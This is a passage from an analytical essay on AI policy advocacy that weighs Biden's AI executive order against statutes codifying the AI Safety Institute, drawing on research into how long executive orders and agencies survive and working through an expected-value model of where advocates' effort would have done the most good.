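The order did traceable damage by giving Cruz his argument against the AISI bill, though some of the Republicans who voted with him to rescind the order supported the institute. But the evidence that the executive route turned the party against AI safety is weak. Ordinary Republicans show little sign of such a turn, and the businesses that lobbied hardest also fought legislation.

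The platform may have been hostile despite the friendly polls because AI was not a leading issue for voters in 2024. Republican politicians could therefore ignore what their supporters told pollsters and listen to donors or to Trump. If Republicans did turn against AI safety, the change that mattered would have been among a few hundred legislators, aides and party officials, whom national polls do not measure.

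There was also only one Biden order, and the donors' move to Trump, SB 1047 and a presidential election all followed within fourteen months. No comparable country or period had the same politics without the order. Repeating the survey of local officials in 2024, with the questions from 2022 and 2023, would have provided better evidence. It would have shown whether support among Republican officials, which had been growing, fell after Biden acted and before Trump won.

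## Research on how long orders and agencies last, and a worked allocation of effort

When Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in 2023, political scientists had already spent decades studying how often new governments undo the work of old ones. They had found that most executive orders survive a change of president and that agencies created by statute face roughly half the risk of closure that other agencies do. Anyone relying on these findings would have been too optimistic about Order 14110, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

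### How long executive orders last

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating how long something lasts before a particular event ends it. She examined how an order's lifespan related to fixed features of the order and to the politics around it. Her results supported the idea that presidents mostly revoke orders they disagree with ideologically. She also expected orders to be more likely to be revoked if the president who signed them had a friendly Congress, since he would have had less reason to compromise.

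Other political scientists later extended her data to January 2021, which brought the total to nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents had never revoked about three-quarters of them. For non-ceremonial orders, the average chance of revocation during the next full presidential term was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher when the order dated from a period of one-party control.

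Many revocations just cleared out old orders. In 1986 Ronald Reagan issued a single order cancelling more than 360 others, which his staff described as obsolete or inactive. These made up nearly a quarter of all the revocations in Thrower's original data, and leaving them out weakens the estimated effect of politics.

New presidents also seem to reverse few orders early on. George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017) describes work by Pfiffner and Lee, who counted the orders that new presidents reversed in their first 30 days. Nine presidents reversed three or fewer, and Obama reversed the most, with eight. The yearly average differed little after a change of party. The numbers are somewhat larger over a longer period. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, according to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*.

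These averages imply that a Republican successor had roughly a 15% chance of revoking any given Biden order, but they were a bad guide to Executive Order 14110, and advocates had some reason to know it. The averages include thousands of routine orders that no successor cares about. Biden's first-day reversals in 2021 were already a harsher precedent than the older transitions. And once Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel the AI order, the average for other orders was almost irrelevant if he won.

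*Between Two Fires* also helps explain why the danger was greatest at an inauguration. Using orders from 1955 to 2013, it finds that presidents alter fewer of their predecessors' orders when they face a hostile or united Congress, or high public disapproval. A newly elected president whose party controls Congress faces neither obstacle, and Trump was in that position in January 2025. However, Biden signed the order while Republicans held the House, and orders from periods of divided government usually last a little longer.

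Some orders sell, move or assign government property or staff, with effects that a successor can't easily reverse. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders and 30% of the rest. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and other surplus military equipment from local police. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but the Defense Department had already scrapped much of the equipment, and the police did not get it back.

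The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 left nothing lasting behind, because companies could stop reporting as soon as it ended. AISI's published test results, trained staff and working relationships with developers were harder to undo. Advocates who expected a hostile successor administration could have pressed for more of these, such as published test methods that anyone could use.

### How long offices and statutes last

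*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) challenged the old belief that government agencies never die. Lewis listed 426 federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, mostly from the *United States Government Manual*, and found that 251 were gone by the end of 1997. That is 59%, the figure reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article prints 62%. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman had found only 27 terminations in half a century, but it missed every agency created and closed between the two dates it compared.

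Lewis then estimated how several factors affected an agency's hazard, meaning its chance of ending in a given year if it has survived until then. In his model, creation by statute multiplied the hazard by about 0.48 (*e* to the power of the coefficient, −0.73). Having a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created raised the hazard by about two-thirds (coefficient 0.52). The hazard roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress.

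In 2025 AISI faced both dangers, an unfriendly president and a unified government. Multiplying Lewis's two estimates gives a hazard of termination about 3.3 times that of a similar office with a friendly president and a divided government, as AISI had under Biden. AISI avoided Lewis's worst case, in which both branches change hands, because Republicans already held the House when the Commerce Department founded it.

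Lewis's data also allow a rough guess at the absolute risk of closure, which these ratios don't give. He recorded 251 terminations in 6,477 agency-years, a little under 4% a year. If an office without a statute ran three times that risk under a hostile president, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting a four-year term. If a statute halved that risk, the chance would rise to nearly 80%. Codification might therefore have raised AISI's chance of surviving the term by about 20 percentage points. This estimate is crude because the 4% average already includes agencies with statutes and agencies under hostile presidents.

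Even that may overstate how much a statute protects an agency, because Congress tends to write an agency into law when it already has broad support, and some of the protection may come from that support. Lewis also left out offices too small for the *Manual*, as AISI might have been, and did not count a change of name alone as a termination. By his rule AISI survived 2025 and 2026, although it lost influence and stopped publishing its results, so his data can't show how well a statute protects an agency's influence or its publishing. He suggests in a footnote that specific statutory wording, procedures or budget rules may protect a policy better than an agency's structure does.

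Advocates who wanted such terms would have needed the agreement of a president who had reasons to refuse. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, points out that Congress has often insulated agencies from presidential control, and that presidents will struggle to manage the government if the insulated agencies are the ones that last. Biden's staff, like Trump's, had an interest in being able to direct the testing office.

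A statute does not protect a programme from later Congresses either. William Howell, Christopher Berry and Barry Burden examined all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, alterations and elimination, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The rate rose when control of Congress changed parties, and eliminations jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration.

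Scheffler (2024) describes the same process within the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law. Congress or the courts have repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential parts, and some never took effect. He blames this partly on "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which concessions that help a bill pass can make the resulting law easier to dismantle. Obernolte made such a concession in 2026 when he accepted a small authorisation for CAISI to keep his bill moving.

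Good performance may not save an office either. In Britain between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and agencies that met their targets were no safer than those that missed them. Agencies that depended less on government-voted budgets had some protection. The finding about targets is a slight reason to doubt that AISI's usefulness would protect it, as Reich hoped, though AISI offered Trump's officials something more specific than good scores against targets.

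### The election as it looked in late 2023

The order's survival depended mostly on who would win in November 2024. Since the Second World War, eight of the twelve presidents who had sought another term had won it, which would put Biden's chance at about two in three. But he was unpopular, and in early November 2023, less than a week after he signed the order, a New York Times and Siena College poll showed Trump ahead in five of six swing states.

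Polls a year before an election are too unreliable to have justified confidence in either result. A fair estimate of Biden's chance of winning would have been between one in two and two in three. Another Republican might have kept parts of the order, but Trump was far ahead in the race for the nomination. After he promised in December to cancel the order, it was reasonable to give it close to an even chance of surviving beyond January 2025.

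### A worked example

A simple formula can combine these considerations. Let a measure's value be

V = p × s × Σ (wₜ × qₜ),

where *p* is the chance that the government adopts it, *s* is its strength, *wₜ* is the importance of year *t*, and *qₜ* is the chance that the measure is still in force that year. The sum runs over the years 2024 to 2028. All the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose Biden has a 90% chance of signing an executive order with a strength of 1. If signed, the order is certain to be in force in 2024 and has a 50% chance of being in force in each year from 2025 to 2028. Its expected time in force is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 years, and if every year counts equally, its value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Suppose an equally strong statute, once passed, has a 95% chance of being in force in each of the five years. Its expected time in force is 4.75 years, so it matches the order's value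 if its chance of passing is 2.7 ÷ 4.75, or about 57%.

If only 2026 to 2028 matter, the order's value falls to 1.35 and the statute needs a 47% chance. The statute's strength changes the comparison much more. If it is five times as strong as the order, it needs only about an 11% chance with equal weights, or 9% if only those three years matter.

The next table gives these results and shows how they move when a single assumption changes.

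| Assumption | Value of the order | Chance an equally strong statute needs | Chance a statute five times as strong needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five years count equally | 2.7 | 57% | 11% |
| Only 2026 to 2028 count | 1.35 | 47% | 9% |
| Only 2024 counts | 0.9 | 95% | 19% |
| Equal weights; order survives at the historical rate after a change of party (0.85) | 3.96 | 83% | 17% |
| Equal weights; the next president is certain to revoke the order | 0.9 | 19% | 4% |
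| Equal weights; statute can't take effect before 2025 | 2.7 | 71% | 14% |

The order rates above an equally strong statute on almost any assumption that was reasonable in 2023, since nobody could have given such a bill a 50% chance of passing. The comparison is closer for a much stronger statute, such as a real licensing law. An advocate could rate that above the order if they gave it a one in eight chance of passing, but not if they put the chance at one in fifty, which Congress's record better supports.

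The fifth row is the ex post view, and it makes the statute look far more attractive than it could have looked in 2023.

The formula also uses a fixed value for strength, but an unwilling government can neglect a law without repealing it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that hostile officials run the agencies from 2025 and enforce the statute at half strength. An equally strong statute then needs a 71% chance of passing, the same as if it had arrived a year late.

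### What the totals hide

Advocates in 2023 were deciding how to use the next employee or the next hundred thousand dollars, not choosing between an order and a statute. The best use depended on how much that effort would change the chance of getting each one.

Suppose one more person raises the order's chance of adoption from 90% to 91%, which adds 0.01 × 3, or 0.03. If the same person could raise an equally strong statute's chance from 10% to 12%, that would add 0.02 × 4.75, or about 0.095, three times as much. The statute's total value would still be only 0.57, against the order's 2.7. Someone could therefore think the order was by far the better measure and that the next employee should have worked on Congress. With Reed already leading the order, more work on persuading Biden to sign one probably achieved little.

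The estimate for codification needs a further correction. AISI already existed and might well have survived without a statute, so the bill's value is only the difference it would have made. Given the rough survival figures from Lewis's data and a 50% chance of a hostile president, codifying AISI would have added about 0.25 for an office of strength 1 over the four years from 2025. A bill that only kept the office open would therefore have been worth little, even if it passed. Also requiring the office to publish its findings would have made the bill worth more, because the office would have been stronger in every year it operated.

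The routes also affect one another. If a strong statute is worth 23.75 once it passes (5 × 4.75), the order's 2.7 is about 11% of that. So the order does net harm only if it cuts the strong statute's chance of passing by more than 11 percentage points. If that chance was already below 11%, no backlash could cancel the order's value before 2029. This seriously weakens Green-Lowe's argument about bypassing Congress, though he could answer that resentment might last beyond 2028 and spoil a better opportunity after a disaster. The order certainly hurt the bill to codify AISI, but that bill was much weaker than a licensing law, so losing it mattered less.

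Work on one route could also help another, as when California's legislators borrowed the computing threshold from Biden's executive order. The formula leaves out both harm and help between routes unless someone adjusts the probabilities by hand.

The weights depend on when advocates expected dangerous AI, and they disagreed about that. Anyone who feared a catastrophe in 2024 or 2025 was right to prefer whatever could start at once, even if it might not last. Advocates who expected the danger after 2030 had little reason to care about either measure's first few years and a good reason to build support in both parties. The case for a lasting measure was strongest for people who expected trouble between 2026 and 2028, after the election but too soon to start again from nothing. Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, both in 2026, suggest that those years deserved a high weight, although they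 were not the catastrophes advocates feared most.

### Seven other uses of the effort

The alternatives differ in cost and in how much of them advocates could control. The entries on survival assume a hostile president after 2024.

| Use of effort | Cost | Feasible in 2023? | Likely survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the reporting rule | A few lawyers, some White House attention | Yes, without Congress | A year or more on paper; officials could neglect it |
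| Codifying AISI from the start | A small lobbying team | Possible, but more likely to fail than pass | Good for the office, poor for its budget and influence |
| Requiring sponsors from both parties | Little money, some delay | Yes for bills | Slightly better than for one-party measures |
| Conservative advocates | Perhaps $1.6 million a year for ten people | Partly; suitable people were scarce | Good |
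| Career civil servants | About $3 million for a first group of fellows | Yes | Mixed |
| State bills | Unknown | Yes in California, harder elsewhere | Good unless Congress preempts them |
| Public campaigning | High, for many years | Only a start | Good if voters come to care |

#### The rule and the bill

Finishing the reporting rule looks like the best use of effort, since it needed no votes. If Commerce had issued it by the summer of 2024, the time needed for repeal might have kept the duty in force throughout 2025 and for half of 2026. In the example, the chance that the duty is in force rises from 0.5 to 1 in 2025 and from 0.5 to 0.75 in 2026. The total gain is 0.75, about three times the gain from codifying AISI without new duties.

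The rule could also have failed. A company might have sued, arguing that the Defense Production Act did not allow a permanent reporting duty, and Trump's officials could have ignored the reports. But the work required so little effort that even a modest chance of success would have justified it.

An early bill for AISI offered less benefit for the effort, but it still required little effort. Lewis's footnote on wording and procedures suggests that advocates should have cared most about the bill's terms, though stronger terms are subject to the trade-off Scheffler describes.

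#### Republican sponsors and conservative advocates

For bills, Green-Lowe's rule of insisting on sponsors from both parties would have changed almost nothing, since the proposals with a real chance in 2023 and 2024 already had them. Waiting for Republicans to publicly endorse the executive order, however, would have let any reluctant Republican block a measure that Biden was ready to sign. In the example, that would have put 2.7 at risk. The evidence that agreement between the parties makes an order last is also weak. Orders issued under divided government, including Executive Order 14110, are only about 3 points less likely to be revoked in the next term.

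Hiring conservatives is a better way to seek Republican support, because groups can do it without stopping other work. Green-Lowe advised groups to recruit staff from whichever party they lacked. He also thought about four hours of training would keep most advocates from using partisan language, which would be worthwhile but wouldn't have won Cruz's support.

Leicht doubted that a new vocabulary or a new title would help if the agenda stayed the same, because politicians would soon recognise the people and proposals they had rejected the year before. He asked which of their 2023 recommendations safety advocates were willing to give up. Conservative advocates would therefore have needed the freedom to drop demands, and funders would have had to accept the result. A team that started in early 2023 would have had nearly two years before Republicans took control of Washington. Its relationships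 would have become more valuable on inauguration day, when the relationships of advocates close to Biden lost most of their value.

#### Civil servants

Advocates already placed people in government, but many were fellows on temporary terms or officials who left with Biden. Helping more of them into permanent jobs early in 2023 would have let some finish their probation before the next inauguration. They would still not have been safe, since Trump had tried in October 2020 to remove job protection from many officials who worked on policy, and NIST lost many permanent staff through resignations in 2025.

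Still, civil servants were useful under every later scenario. A new statute would have needed experts to carry it out, and so did Trump's own testing order. Paul Christiano's continued work at CAISI shows that even a prominent safety researcher could stay on. A successor also has trouble completely reversing the effects of hiring, because a dismissed expert can take the same knowledge to a state government, a company or UK AISI.

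#### States and the public

In early 2025 Leicht listed another SB 1047-style fight in California among several opportunities that were tempting but likely to backfire. He feared that opponents would blame the safety movement for every unpopular clause in a broad state bill, and he thought it "very unlikely that Texas legislation will meaningfully shape" the most important events. By the end of that year, California and New York had both enacted frontier laws. His warning applies better to broad bills than to the narrow ones those states passed. He was right that distant states have little influence over the main developers, though California, where most of them are based, was an exception.

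Public campaigning has the weakest short-term case. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. By then Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, had reported raising more than $75 million. If campaigners struggled to draw a crowd in 2026, they would have found it harder in 2023.

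Campaigners answer that they started too late and spoke to too few people. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress would eventually act on AI, and that whichever organised groups turned up would shape the law. He wants safety advocates to join people worried about jobs, surveillance and children. Leicht fears that catastrophic risk would then be left out of any law that passed. A 2025 poll by Seismic put existential risk last among the public's worries about AI, which supports both views because advocates need allies and those allies have other priorities.

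Careless language also makes campaigning risky. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement after little more than two weeks, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the right response to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording. In 2023, a careless campaign could have lost advocates the access that let them work through the executive branch.

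Public support is useful because a president can't revoke it. *Between Two Fires* finds that public disapproval restrains presidents most when they want large changes, such as revoking an order outright. It would have taken far more than one grant cycle to make AI enough of a voting issue that cancelling the order would have hurt Trump politically.

If the field had found ten more people in early 2023, it might sensibly have assigned two to press Commerce on the reporting rule, four with Republican backgrounds to work on Congress and an early AISI bill, two to recruit permanent civil servants, and two to prepare a narrow bill in California. These numbers are a judgement and could easily shift by one or two. This plan would not have required taking anyone off the work on Biden's order.
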